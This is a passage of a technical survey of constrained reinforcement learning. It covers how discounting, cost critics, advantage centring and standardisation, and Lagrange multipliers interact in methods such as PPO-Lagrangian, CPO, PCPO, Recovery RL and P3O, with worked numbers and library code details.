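| 0.999 | 15.8 | 40 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 |

At $\gamma_c = 0.95$ the unconverted limit has no effect, because even an agent that is unsafe at every step has a discounted cost of only 20.

*Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* uses the same relation for episodes that never end. If expected cost is at most $\epsilon$ at every step, discounted cost is at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so a discounted limit $d$ corresponds to $\epsilon = (1-\gamma)d$ per step. With $d = 25$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon$ is 0.25, which again gives a total of 250 over 1,000 steps. The paper notes that meeting the per-step limit is sufficient but not necessary for meeting the discounted one, since an agent can exceed $\epsilon$ at some steps and stay far enough below it at others.

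The conversion assumes that cost is spread evenly over the episode. At $\gamma_c = 0.99$, an agent that starts its episode with two unsafe steps has used 1.99 of the converted limit of 2.5, and a third unsafe step right after them would exceed it. An agent that stays safe for 367 steps can be unsafe at every one of the remaining 633 and still meet the limit. A policy that doesn't observe the time can't deliberately postpone its violations, but in many tasks the danger tends to come at a particular point in the episode, for example when a robot has to cross open ground before it reaches the clutter around its goal. A program could measure the ratio of discounted to episodic cost in each batch and multiply $d$ by it. But the ratio would change with the policy, and a program that has measured episodic cost may as well compare it with $d$ directly.

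Discounting matters less in short episodes. Achiam and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.995$ in all their experiments, with episodes of 15 steps for a point robot that collected apples among bombs and 1,000 steps for a humanoid that ran in a circle. If cost is spread evenly over the episode, the discounted sum is 97 per cent of the undiscounted sum over 15 steps and 20 per cent over 1,000. The paper defines its limits on discounted cost, so the humanoid's limit of 10 allows about 50 units of undiscounted cost per episode under the same assumption. A later paper that used 10 as a limit on undiscounted cost would set a constraint about five times as strict.

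### Measured cost and predicted cost

PPO-Lagrangian normally updates its multiplier with measured episodic cost, so the limit needs no conversion. Because Achiam and colleagues write the same update formula for a discounted $J_c$, a reader has to check the code to see whether the program discounts the sum.

When the program uses measured cost, $\gamma_c$ affects only the cost advantages, and through them the direction of each policy update. Suppose that two actions each earn 0.5 of extra reward and each cause one unit of cost, one after 10 steps and the other after 200. Both add the same amount to episodic cost. At $\gamma_c = 0.99$ their cost advantages are about 0.90 and 0.13, so with a multiplier of $\nu = 1$ the update discourages the action with the early cost and encourages the one with the late cost. Discouraging both takes a multiplier above 3.7. But at $\nu = 4$ the agent also avoids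 any action that causes one unit of cost 10 steps later unless the action earns more than 3.6 in reward. The multiplier can still bring episodic cost down to the limit, but the agent gives up too much reward to avoid early costs.

Reward predictions are discounted too, by $\gamma$. If $\gamma_c = \gamma$, a reward and a cost at the same distance shrink by the same proportion. With $\gamma_c = 0.999$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost 100 steps away weighs about 2.5 times as much against a reward at that distance as it would with equal factors. Raising $\gamma_c$ alone therefore makes the agent more cautious about distant events, even if $\nu$ stays the same. Anyone comparing two values of $\gamma_c$ has to let the multiplier settle before measuring return.

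Some off-policy code compares a critic's prediction with the limit instead. SafeRL-Kit, the toolkit that Zhang and colleagues built for their comparison, contains an off-policy Lagrangian method with the objective

$$\max_{\nu \ge 0} \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_s\bigl[-Q(s, \pi_\theta(s)) + \nu\,\bigl(Q_c(s, \pi_\theta(s)) - \delta\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $Q_c$ is discounted and the limit $\delta$ is 0.1 on all six of their tasks. They report results without discounting, as the percentage of unsafe steps in an episode.

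The states $s$ come from the replay buffer rather than from the start of an episode, so the average gives little weight to early costs, whereas discounting from the start would give little weight to late ones. A late cost enters the predictions for the hundred or so states before it, but a cost in the first few steps has few states before it. For the agent with 25 unit costs, the average prediction over all 1,000 states is about 0.3 if the costs fall in the first 25 steps and 2.5 if they fall in the last 25.

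When the multiplier update compares predicted cost with the limit, the final cost also depends on the critic's accuracy. An update based on measured cost avoids this. If the critic predicts half the true cost, the multiplier stops rising when the true cost is still twice the limit. Gao and colleagues found cost critics that underestimate cost in several environments.

The results of Zhang and colleagues show how far the two numbers can differ. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, a steady share $\rho$ of unsafe steps gives an average prediction near $100\rho$, so their limit of 0.1 corresponds to one unsafe step in 1,000. Over five random seeds, the off-policy Lagrangian agents ended below that on a pole-balancing task, with 0.03 per cent of steps unsafe, but reached 2.5 per cent on a Safety Gym navigation task and 27 per cent on a task with a speed limit for a four-legged robot. Discounting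 can't account for these higher rates, because a correct critic would have predicted averages of about 2.5 and 27 and driven the multiplier up. An inaccurate critic, a multiplier that had not settled or a buffer full of states from older policies could account for them. Zhang and colleagues attribute them to the multiplier, which oscillated and was sensitive to its learning rate.

The limit is this small because it was meant to produce policies with no violations at all. If the prediction is at most $\delta$ in every state, then the expected cost $k$ steps ahead is at most $\delta/\gamma^k$. For $\delta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is 0.11 at ten steps and 0.27 at a hundred. Beyond about 229 steps it exceeds 1, so it no longer restricts a cost that is either 0 or 1.

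### Backward value functions

*Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (Satija, Amortila and Pineau, 2020) also applies a limit at every state, but to the cost of the whole episode, so the cost so far plus the expected cost still to come must not exceed $d$. An ordinary cost critic predicts the cost to come, and a second network, the backward value function, estimates the cost so far. The second network bootstraps from the previous state instead of the next one, so its target is $c_t + V_{\text{back}}(s_{t-1})$. The policy then picks the action closest to its preferred one among those that satisfy the limit.

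The theory uses undiscounted sums over a finite episode. In the experiments, both cost estimates use a discount factor of 0.99, while the learning curves show undiscounted cost and return. Satija and colleagues say they added the discount for consistency with their baselines, but they don't measure its effect. They also acknowledge a gap between theory and implementation, but that gap concerns the assumption that the states follow a stationary distribution, not the discounting.

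One of their tasks is a two-legged robot with a speed limit, in episodes of 200 steps with a cost limit of $d = 50$. An agent that just meets the cost limit at an even rate incurs 0.25 per step. The discounted estimate of its total cost is 21.7 at the start of the episode and 31.5 at the midpoint, where discounting removes the least because it applies in both directions from the current step. The estimate therefore stays well below 50 throughout the episode, and an agent incurring cost at an even rate could reach about 79 units per episode before the condition took effect.

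Two other features of the method have the opposite effect and tighten the constraint. A limit that must hold at every state is generally stricter than one that must hold on average from the start, as Satija and colleagues note. They also tried lowering the limit by 20 per cent to allow for errors in the networks. Of the three simulated robot tasks, this helped only on the one with the speed limit, which had the longest episodes. The midpoint estimate captures 63 per cent of the true total on that task, compared with 85 per cent on a task of 65 steps and 96 per cent on a task of 15. Uncorrected discounting would produce this pattern, but three tasks are too few to rule out coincidence.

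The agents kept to the limit for most of training and did so better than an earlier method based on Lyapunov functions. The exception was the 65-step task with PPO, where some runs got stuck with policies that violated the limit. The looseness from discounting evidently did not lead to persistent violations elsewhere, but these results can't separate its effect from that of the strict condition at every state.

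### Scaling the surrogate in CPO-style code

CPO puts measured and predicted cost into one inequality. In the form that Achiam and colleagues derive, the new policy $\pi$ has to satisfy

$$J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_k,\, a \sim \pi}\bigl[A_c(s,a)\bigr] \le d.$$

The expectation is a per-step average, whereas $J_c$ is a total. In the discounted problem, step $t$ has weight $\gamma^t$, and the weights sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying the average by this sum gives a total that the program can add to $J_c$.

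If the program replaces $J_c$ with measured episodic cost, every step has weight 1 and the weights add up to $T$. The average must then be multiplied by $T$ instead of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Dividing the excess $J_c - d$ by $T$ and leaving the average unchanged has the same effect. For $T = 1000$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the two factors are 1,000 and 100, and they are equal only when the episode lasts $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Even with the factor $T$, advantages from a discounted critic leave out most of an action's effect on cost beyond the critic's horizon, so the estimate has the right scale only for effects that come soon.

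A wrong factor changes how CPO behaves near the limit. Suppose an allowed policy step can change episodic cost by at most 20 units. A program that scales by 100 instead of 1,000 estimates this maximum at 2, and one that omits the factor estimates it at 0.02. If the policy is 5 units below the limit, the correctly scaled program calculates that a step towards more reward might break the limit, so it restrains the step. The other two calculate that no allowed step could use up the 5 units, so they drop the constraint and may end up as much as 15 units over the limit. The line search doesn't catch this because it checks the same estimate.

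If the policy is instead 5 units above the limit, the correctly scaled program can return to the limit and use any remaining freedom to earn reward. In the other two, no allowed step appears to restore the limit, so the update leaves out reward. A factor that is too small therefore makes CPO act roughly like a switch, ignoring cost below the limit and reward above it. This follows from the feasibility test in the appendix of Achiam et al., and would probably show up as a cost curve that swings around the limit.

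OmniSafe's *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* documents PCPO, a variant of CPO that first takes a step towards more reward and then moves the policy back to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. It gives the condition as $J_c(\pi_k) + \mathbb{E}[A_c] \le d$, with no factor on the advantage term. The code computes the gradient of the cost loss and passes a variable named `ep_costs`, which suggests measured episodic cost, as the size of the violation. The listing does not rescale either quantity to match the other, though the loss function it calls could.

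In PCPO, the part of the update that removes an excess $J_c - d$ is

$$-\frac{J_c - d}{a^\top L^{-1} a}\,L^{-1}a,$$

where $a$ is the gradient of the average cost advantage and $L$ defines the distance that the projection minimises. If $a$ is too small by a factor of 1,000, this correction is 1,000 times too long. A search over step lengths follows and may shorten it, but the search would then be deciding how far the policy moves, and the formula would no longer have much to do with it.

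### CPO's search over λ_c

The GAE parameter $\lambda_c$ also reduces the influence of later costs and is easy to confuse with $\gamma_c$. Achiam and colleagues even describe $\lambda_c = 1$ as "failing to discount the constraint advantages". But $\lambda_c$ doesn't change what the critic predicts, so converting the limit involves only $\gamma_c$. OmniSafe has separate settings for $\gamma_c$ and $\lambda_c$, `cost_gamma` and `lam_c`, alongside `gamma` and `lam` for reward.

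GAE shrinks the weight on each successive temporal-difference error by a factor of $\gamma_c\lambda_c$, so the estimate relies on roughly $1/(1-\gamma_c\lambda_c)$ steps of observed cost. At the CPO experiments' discount factor of 0.995, the three values of $\lambda_c$ that Achiam and colleagues searched over give very different horizons.

| $\lambda_c$ | Approximate horizon in steps | Reported outcome on the more complex robots |
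|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | best, and used in the experiments |
| 0.92 | 12 | nearly as good |
| 1 | 200 | overestimated constraint gradient, unsafe steps |

For reward, $\lambda$ was 0.95, which gives a horizon of about 18 steps. The point robot did equally well whatever the value of $\lambda_c$. Its episodes lasted at most 65 steps, so even with $\lambda_c = 1$ the sum of observed costs had at most 65 terms.

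Noise probably explains why a long horizon inflated the gradient. Suppose the true gradient $b$ has length 1 and the estimate $\hat b$ adds an independent random error of length 2. The squared length of the estimate is then about $1 + 4 = 5$. If the policy moves along $-\hat b$, the predicted fall in cost is proportional to 5, but the expected real fall is proportional to 1, because the random part of the step doesn't change cost on average. CPO stops as soon as the predicted fall is large enough to meet the limit, and by then the real cost has barely fallen. This can happen even if the critic is unbiased.

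For the four-legged robot and the humanoid running in circles, CPO added a prediction of failure over the next 20 steps to the cost, which gave a warning well before the violation. The early warning matters because the horizon is only two steps and the robot needs time to turn. A low $\lambda_c$ loses less with this added cost than with a signal that stays at zero until the robot leaves the safe area. The four-legged robot that collected apples also trained with $\lambda_c = 0.5$, but its added cost had a weight of only 0.01, so most of the foresight had to come from the critic. The same setting may not work as well in code that uses the raw cost and a less accurate critic.

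### The case for an undiscounted critic

With $\gamma_c = 1$, the critic predicts the reported quantity and the limit needs no conversion. In some tasks the prediction also has a direct meaning. In the setting of Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, cost is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, and a violation ends the episode. No episode can contain more than one unit of cost. The undiscounted sum is therefore 1 if a violation occurs and 0 if none does, and its expected value is the probability of a violation. The critic learns from the recursion

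$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\bigr],$$

in which $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ plays the part of $\gamma_c$.

Recovery RL trains two policies. A task policy proposes each action, and if $Q_{\text{risk}}$ for that action exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$, a recovery policy trained to minimise risk acts instead. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 1$, a threshold of 0.1 means that the recovery policy takes over when the chance of a violation exceeds 10 per cent. With discounting, the same threshold also sets how early the recovery policy takes over. A violation that is certain to happen $k$ steps ahead has a predicted risk of $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^k$, which exceeds 0.1 up to 10 steps ahead at $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.8$ and up to 44 steps ahead at 0.95.

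The critic's output can be read as a probability only if violations end the episode. The code of Thananjeyan and colleagues passes this output through a sigmoid, which keeps it between 0 and 1, so it can represent a probability but not the sum of several violations. In SafeRL-Kit, which also includes Recovery RL, episodes evidently continue after a violation on the speed-limit task, since an unconstrained agent spent 95 per cent of its steps over the speed limit. The predicted sum there can approach 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so a threshold of 0.1 is much stricter than allowing a 10 per cent chance of a violation. The Recovery RL agent still exceeded the speed limit in 15 per cent of its steps. A stricter threshold should have led to fewer violations, so errors in the risk critic, the explanation Zhang and colleagues give, seem more likely to be the cause than the change in the threshold's meaning.

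In the original experiments on six simulated tasks, Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$ for Recovery RL and then used the same values for the other methods. All the methods therefore trained their critics in the same way, but a discount factor that suits switching between two policies may not suit a Lagrangian penalty, so part of Recovery RL's advantage may come from the tuning.

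### The case against a long cost horizon

Thananjeyan and colleagues also varied $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ on its own, mapping the pretrained risk critic's predictions for their navigation tasks at several values. Higher values made predicted risk rise more gradually towards the obstacles, which gives earlier warning. At the highest values, high predicted risk covered so much of the map that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart. The maps show a clear effect on the critic, but they include no violation counts, and the agent with the best-looking map may not be the safest.

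The critic may have been right about those states. If a clumsy policy has a 1 per cent chance of hitting a wall at each step in open space, it has a 95 per cent chance of hitting one within 300 steps. In a state from which it will certainly hit the wall in three steps, the chance is 100 per cent. An accurate undiscounted critic therefore predicts 0.95 and 1, values that a network can easily fail to tell apart. At $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.9$ the predictions are about 0.09 and 0.73. For pretraining, the experimenters steered the agent towards the nearest obstacle, so a violation was likely from almost anywhere in the data. The undiscounted probabilities should separate as the policy improves, so the problem should be worst early in training.

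Noise also grows with the horizon. If each of 1,000 steps has an independent 2.5 per cent chance of a unit cost, the standard deviation is about 1.1 for discounted cost at $\gamma_c = 0.99$ and about 4.9 for episodic cost. An action that adds a unit of cost shortly afterwards raises both sums by about the same amount, but detecting the difference in episodic cost takes about 20 times as many samples. A lower $\lambda_c$ removes much of this noise if the critic's predictions are good.

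A critic that bootstraps also learns more slowly as $\gamma_c$ approaches 1. Each full round of updates is only guaranteed to reduce the largest error to $\gamma_c$ times its previous value. In the worst case, reducing an initial error to 1 per cent of its size takes about 460 rounds at $\gamma_c = 0.99$ and 4,600 at 0.999. At $\gamma_c = 1$ this guarantee disappears, and convergence depends on episodes ending. Code that fits its critic to complete sums of observed costs avoids this delay, but its training targets are noisier.

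Time limits also cause difficulty for an undiscounted critic if its observations don't include the time. An agent with a steady cost of 0.025 per step has about 24.8 units ahead of it at step 10 of a 1,000-step episode and 0.25 at step 990. The critic receives both targets for the same state and learns a value in between. At $\gamma_c = 0.99$, the target stays close to 2.5 until about the last 300 steps. Bootstrapping at the time limit would remove the difference between early and late states, but with $\gamma_c = 1$ the critic would then have no finite value to learn, because the sum of a steady cost grows without limit.

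A long horizon is also unnecessary where the agent can still avoid a violation shortly before it happens. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a racing car that can brake for an obstacle 20 steps ahead and so gains nothing from planning further. At $\gamma_c = 0.99$, a collision 20 steps away keeps 82 per cent of its weight. Choosing between a short route through obstacles and a longer clear one needs a longer horizon. If the obstacles lie 300 steps beyond the fork, a collision there keeps 5 per cent of its weight at $\gamma_c = 0.99$ and 74 per cent at 0.999.

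## Centring and rescaling cost advantages

The cost critic and its discount factor determine what a cost advantage measures. Before the policy update uses the advantages, most code also shifts them or changes their scale. Centring subtracts the batch mean $\mu_c$ from every cost advantage. Standardising also divides by the batch's standard deviation $\sigma_c$:

$$\text{centred: } A_c - \mu_c \qquad\qquad \text{standardised: } \frac{A_c - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}.$$

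Centring has little effect on the direction of the update, because adding the same number to every advantage leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. Action probabilities sum to 1, so the policy can't make every action more likely at once. In a finite batch, centring mainly removes noise, for example when the critic's predictions are all too low by a similar amount. Dividing by $\sigma_c$ has a larger effect because it changes the weight of cost relative to reward.

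### The code in OmniSafe's buffer

OmniSafe has a setting called `standardized_cost_adv`, which its training code passes to the data buffer. When this setting and the matching one for reward are on, the buffer does the following, in simplified form:

```
adv_r = (adv_r - mean_r) / (std_r + 1e-8)
adv_c = adv_c - mean_c
```

Despite its name, the cost setting only centres cost advantages. The accompanying comment describes how the buffer standardises reward advantages, but it is wrong that "the same trick" applies to cost. The same two lines appear in OmniSafe's buffers for single and parallel environments. A paper that reports standardised cost advantages because this setting was on would be wrong, since the code never divides them by their standard deviation. Anyone who compares such results with those of safety-starter-agents should also check the safety-starter-agents buffer, since the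 same $\nu$ can give cost a different weight in each program.

The buffer receives a single discount factor, `gamma`, which OmniSafe's advantage function applies to both reward and cost. OmniSafe does not pass the separate `cost_gamma` setting to the buffer, so changing it has no effect on these cost advantages.

### Deriving the effective multiplier

Let $s_r$ and $s_c$ be the numbers by which a program divides its reward and cost advantages, with a value of 1 where it doesn't divide. After centring, the combined advantage is

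$$\frac{A_r - \mu_r}{s_r} - \nu\,\frac{A_c - \mu_c}{s_c} = \frac{1}{s_r}\Bigl[(A_r - \mu_r) - \nu\,\frac{s_r}{s_c}\,(A_c - \mu_c)\Bigr].$$

The factor $1/s_r$ in front applies to both signals and only changes the size of the update. Inside the brackets, reward has a weight of 1, so the weight on cost is the effective multiplier:

$$\nu_{\text{eff}} = \nu\,\frac{s_r}{s_c}.$$

Suppose that $\nu = 0.5$ and that the standard deviations of the reward and cost advantages are $\sigma_r = 2$ and $\sigma_c = 0.1$. The last column shows the value of $\nu$ that gives each program an effective multiplier of 2.

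| Treatment | $\nu_{\text{eff}}$ at $\nu = 0.5$ | $\nu$ needed for $\nu_{\text{eff}} = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 0.5 | 2 |
| Reward standardised, cost centred | 1 | 1 |
| Both standardised | 10 | 0.1 |
| Combined advantage standardised as a whole | 0.5 | 2 |

The same action can therefore become more likely in one program and less likely in another. If an action's reward advantage is 1 above the batch mean and its cost advantage is 0.3 above, the combined advantage is 0.85 without scaling, 0.35 with the cost only centred, and −1 with both standardised, so only the third program makes the action less likely.

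### Dividing by 1 + ν

SafePO divides the combined advantage by $1 + \nu$ so that a large multiplier doesn't inflate the update. OmniSafe does the same, as do Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. With $u = \nu/(1+\nu)$, the result is

$$\frac{A_r - \nu A_c}{1+\nu} = (1-u)\,A_r - u\,A_c.$$

The weights now add up to 1, but their ratio $u/(1-u)$ is still $\nu$. The division therefore leaves every effective multiplier in the table unchanged and affects only the size of the update.

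Dividing the combined advantage by $1 + \nu$ keeps its size steady only if the reward and cost advantages are about equally large. Suppose a program standardises the reward advantage but only centres the cost advantage, and $\sigma_c = 0.01$. Cost matters as much as reward only once $\nu$ reaches 100. Dividing by 101 then reduces each contribution to about 0.01, whereas reward alone contributed 1 at $\nu = 0$. If Adam trains the policy, it restores most of the lost step size, but not the balance with terms that the program doesn't divide, such as the entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. OmniSafe's *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* shows a loss for FOCOPS, a simpler relative of CPO, in which the code divides the advantage by $1 + \nu$ and then adds the entropy bonus at full strength. At $\nu = 100$, the bonus weighs about 100 times as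 much relative to reward as it did at $\nu = 0$.

### What happens when violations become rare

The spread $\sigma_c$ depends on how often the agent does something unsafe. In the simplest case, a share $p$ of the samples contains one unit of cost, the rest contain none, and the critic predicts the average everywhere. Then $\sigma_c = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

| Share of unsafe samples | $\sigma_c$ | Standardised cost advantage of an unsafe sample |
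|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| 2.5% | 0.16 | 6.2 |
| 0.5% | 0.07 | 14.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 31.6 |

Real cost advantages are less extreme because GAE spreads each violation over the steps before it, but the trend is the same. Standardising gives the cost signal the same overall strength whether violations are common or rare. *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion* (Lee, Schroth and colleagues, 2023) counts this as a benefit, because the cost signal doesn't weaken in the update as the agent becomes safer.

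The drawback is clearest in a batch without any violations, where the cost advantages consist entirely of the critic's prediction errors. If these have a standard deviation of 0.01, standardising multiplies them by 100, and the noise then affects the policy update as much as the cost advantages from a batch full of collisions would. The small constant in the denominator, typically $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero but doesn't reduce this effect, whereas a falling multiplier does. The problem is also smaller under a loose limit such as Safety Gym's, because an agent that just meets the limit still has plenty of violations in most batches. Under a limit near zero, most batches from a successful agent may contain none.

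Standardising can also work against the multiplier. If the share of unsafe samples rises from 2.5 to 10 per cent, $\sigma_c$ nearly doubles and the effective multiplier falls by almost half, just when the agent needs a stronger penalty. If the share falls to 0.5 per cent, the effective multiplier more than doubles, although cost is already below the limit. In both cases, updates to the multiplier counteract the change, but they take time. Centring alone avoids this problem because it doesn't divide the cost advantages by $\sigma_c$.

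### A fixed penalty with and without standardising

Lee and colleagues come closest to directly measuring the effect of standardising. They trained a simulated four-legged robot, ANYmal C, to follow velocity commands on flat ground while keeping its joint speeds below 6 radians per second. The limit on violations was zero. One of their algorithms, P3O, subtracts from PPO's objective a penalty proportional to the predicted excess over the limit. The penalty's weight, $\kappa$, stays fixed throughout training. P3O standardises only the reward advantages, while a modified version, N-P3O, also standardises the cost advantages.

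| Algorithm | $\kappa$ | Episode reward | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without constraint | – | 24.96 | 533.44 |
| P3O | 1 | 25.23 | 61.84 |
| P3O | 10 | 25.19 | 5.16 |
| P3O | 30 | 24.88 | 2.95 |
| P3O | 60 | 24.71 | 1.28 |
| P3O | 120 | 24.13 | 0.96 |
| N-P3O | 1 | 24.13 | 0.49 |

At $\kappa = 1$, standardising cut violations by a factor of about 126 and reduced reward by roughly 4 per cent. Raising $\kappa$ to 120 gave ordinary P3O exactly the same reward as N-P3O and about half a violation more per episode, a difference smaller than either reported spread (±1.35 and ±0.88). Dividing by $\sigma_c$ is equivalent to multiplying $\kappa$ by $1/\sigma_c$, so one would expect these results if $\sigma_c$ was around 0.008 for much of training. If so, nearly all of the gap at $\kappa = 1$ comes from the weight on cost. In practice, standardising made $\kappa$ easier to tune,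 since N-P3O worked at the first value tried and P3O needed five attempts.

This comparison changes centring and scaling together, and it uses a fixed weight. For PPO-Lagrangian with a learned multiplier, the argument is based on algebra and source code. Lee and colleagues standardised the cost advantages in all their PPO-Lagrangian runs, so they have no unscaled runs for comparison.

### How far a learned multiplier compensates

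If $\nu$ is learned, it can compensate for a constant scaling factor, so the factor shouldn't change the final policy as long as training settles. If the task needs an effective multiplier of 2 to keep cost at the limit, $\nu$ can settle at 2, 1 or 0.1 depending on the scaling, as in the earlier example, and the policy updates differ only in size. The scaling is more likely to matter when the factor changes, when $\nu$ starts far from the value it needs or moves slowly, or when the code caps $\nu$.

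Batch standardising scales the cost advantages by a factor that changes between batches. If $\sigma_c$ halves from one batch to the next, the effective multiplier doubles at once. To compensate, $\nu$ has to halve, say from 1 to 0.5, which takes around 14 updates with SafePO's learning rate of 0.035 and Adam steps of about that size. Stooke and colleagues also note that the balance between reward and cost can shift considerably within a single run. A program that only centres cost but standardises the reward is also exposed to such shifts, through changes in $\sigma_r$.

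The starting value and learning rate determine how long the multiplier $\nu$ takes to reach the right level. If it starts at SafePO's initial value of 0.001 and rises by 0.035 per update, it reaches 0.1 after about 3 updates, 1 after 29 and 2 after 57. Ray and colleagues' Point and Car runs last about 333 updates, so 57 updates is about a sixth of training. If the rewards of the unscaled program were ten times as large, $\nu$ would have to reach 20, which would take about 570 updates, longer than the whole run.

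Stooke and colleagues tested this on a Safety Gym task in which the Point robot has to reach goals, with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. The best policy is the same in all three cases, but the multiplier it requires grows with the reward. The learning curves differed dramatically. With rewards ten times as large, training proceeded as if the multiplier's settings were ten times too small, and $\nu$ had still not reached its full value by the end. Their remedy multiplies the cost gradient by

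$$\beta = \frac{\lVert \nabla J_r \rVert}{\lVert \nabla J_c \rVert},$$

the ratio of the lengths of the two policy gradients. At $\nu = 1$, reward and cost then pull equally hard. With this factor, the three sets of curves were nearly identical. Standardising the reward advantages would also have cancelled the tenfold change, since $\sigma_r$ grows with the reward. Like standardising, however, $\beta$ divides by something that becomes small and noisy when violations are rare.

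Changing the units of cost causes a different problem. For example, an environment might count 10 per violation instead of 1, with the limit raised from 25 to 250. If the cost advantages are only centred, the required multiplier is a tenth as large, but the plain update rule takes steps ten times as large because $J_c - d$ has grown tenfold. The multiplier then moves 100 times faster relative to the distance it has to cover, and may overshoot its target badly. If the reward and cost advantages are both standardised, the target doesn't change and only the steps grow tenfold, an increase that Adam mostly removes.

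In Lee and colleagues' PPO-Lagrangian runs, a poor starting value for the multiplier left the robot barely doing its task. With an initial setting of 0 and a learning rate of 0.001, it had 0.02 violations per episode but a reward of only 1.69. Fixed settings of −0.5 and −1.5 gave rewards of 1.81 and 25.05, the latter with 4.42 violations. Negative multipliers would reward violations, so the code presumably converts these settings into positive weights. Under the usual exponential or softplus conversion, the weights for −0.5 and −1.5 differ by less than a factor of three. So even with standardised advantages, a small change in weight determined whether the robot followed its commands. The cost limit of zero made this worse because the multiplier could only grow, so training couldn't correct a starting value that was too high.

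A cap on the multiplier can prevent it from compensating for the scaling. OmniSafe's FOCOPS sets this cap with `lagrangian_upper_bound`. Suppose the cap is 1 and the task needs an effective multiplier of 4. With the spreads from the earlier example, the effective multiplier can reach 1 without scaling, 2 with cost only centred and 20 with both standardised. Only the last program can bring cost down to the limit, and the other two settle above it however long they train. Here the scaling changes the final cost as well as the path towards it. According to OmniSafe's documentation, removing the cap doesn't appear to reduce FOCOPS's performance much, so a high cap or none is the simplest way to avoid the problem.

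### Standardised advantages in CPO

CPO has no learned multiplier that could compensate for wrongly scaled cost advantages. Its linearised constraint, $c + b^\top\Delta\theta \le 0$, works only if $b$ and the measured excess $c$ are in the same units. Standardising the cost advantages with $\sigma_c = 0.1$ makes $b$ ten times too large but leaves $c$ unchanged.

If the linear model is otherwise accurate, a step meant to remove the whole excess then removes only a tenth of it. Halving the excess takes about 7 updates, and reducing it to a tenth takes 22. Below the limit, the same error makes CPO more restrictive than necessary. With 5 units to spare, it allows a predicted increase of 5, which is a real increase of 0.5. An inflated $b$ also makes CPO overestimate how much a single update can reduce cost, so it may keep optimizing reward when it should only be reducing cost to get back under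 the limit.

Standardising reward doesn't cause this problem in CPO. Dividing $g$ by a positive number leaves the best step unchanged, because the trust region already limits how far the policy can move. Centring the cost advantages is also harmless, since it doesn't change the expected value of $b$. Standardising reward and centring cost, as OmniSafe does, is therefore sound for CPO. This may be why the shared buffer treats the two signals differently, even though the setting's name and comment suggest otherwise.

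A program can still standardise cost if it rescales the whole inequality. Lee and colleagues start from the discounted constraint, multiply it by $1-\gamma$ and substitute $A_c = \mu_c + \sigma_c \tilde A_c$, where $\tilde A_c$ is the standardised advantage. Dividing by $\sigma_c$ then gives

$$\frac{(1-\gamma)(J_c - d) + \mu_c}{\sigma_c} + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\tilde A_c\bigr] \le 0.$$

The excess and the advantages now have the same divisor, so a policy satisfies this inequality exactly when it satisfies the original one. N-P3O uses the left side as its penalty. A CPO program that standardised its advantages would need the same correction to $c$.

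### Normalising the raw cost

Some programs rescale the cost itself, before it is used to train a critic or compute advantages. SafePO and OmniSafe both have a `cost_normalize` setting alongside those for rewards and observations. A typical normaliser keeps a running estimate of the signal's spread and divides each new value by it. Because this estimate draws on many batches, it changes more slowly than $\sigma_c$ does under batch standardising, so the multiplier has more time to adjust. Stooke and colleagues suggest running normalisation of rewards and costs as an alternative to $\beta$, but didn't test it.

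The main risk is that the limit and the cost are in different units. If the normaliser divides cost by 0.16, an episodic cost of 25 becomes about 156. A multiplier updated by comparing this number with an unchanged limit of 25 keeps rising until the true episodic cost falls to 4. If the normaliser also subtracts the running mean, the average normalised cost is close to zero whatever the agent does. The normalised episode total then stays below 25, and $\nu$ falls to zero even if the agent violates the constraint. A safe program uses the normalised cost only for the critic and the advantages, and compares the raw total with the limit. For CPO, it must also convert $c$ into the normalised units.

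Normalising the cost can also disturb the critic, because its targets shift whenever the running estimate changes. If the program then standardises the cost advantages in each batch, the normaliser's scale cancels out, and the normaliser affects only how the critic trains. SafePO's documentation reports that normalising observations consistently improved results, but normalising rewards didn't always help, particularly on two tasks with speed limits for simulated walking robots. The documentation gives no results for normalising cost, and the environment wrapper in its example code normalises only the observations.

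### Several constraints

With several constraints, each cost has its own multiplier $\nu_k$ and its own spread $\sigma_k$. If the program standardises each signal separately, the effective multipliers are $\nu_k\sigma_r/\sigma_k$, and a rare cost has as much total influence per unit of $\nu_k$ as a frequent one. In the simple model above, violation rates of 0.1 and 32 per cent give spreads of 0.03 and 0.47, so without scaling the rarer cost would need a multiplier about 15 times as large to have the same influence. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025) uses normalised P3O with a separate mean, standard deviation, limit and penalty weight for every constraint. Separate scaling matters more there than in Lagrangian methods, because the penalty weights stay fixed during training.

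*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of standardising rewards and costs. Its method builds on GRPO, an algorithm for fine-tuning language models that has no critic. GRPO generates a group of attempts from the same starting point and standardises their total rewards within the group. One version of the constrained method forms the weighted sum $\nu_0 R - \sum_k \nu_k C_k$ first and then standardises it. The other standardises the reward $R$ and each cost $C_k$ separately, then combines them with the same weights. The weights are learned and always sum to 1.

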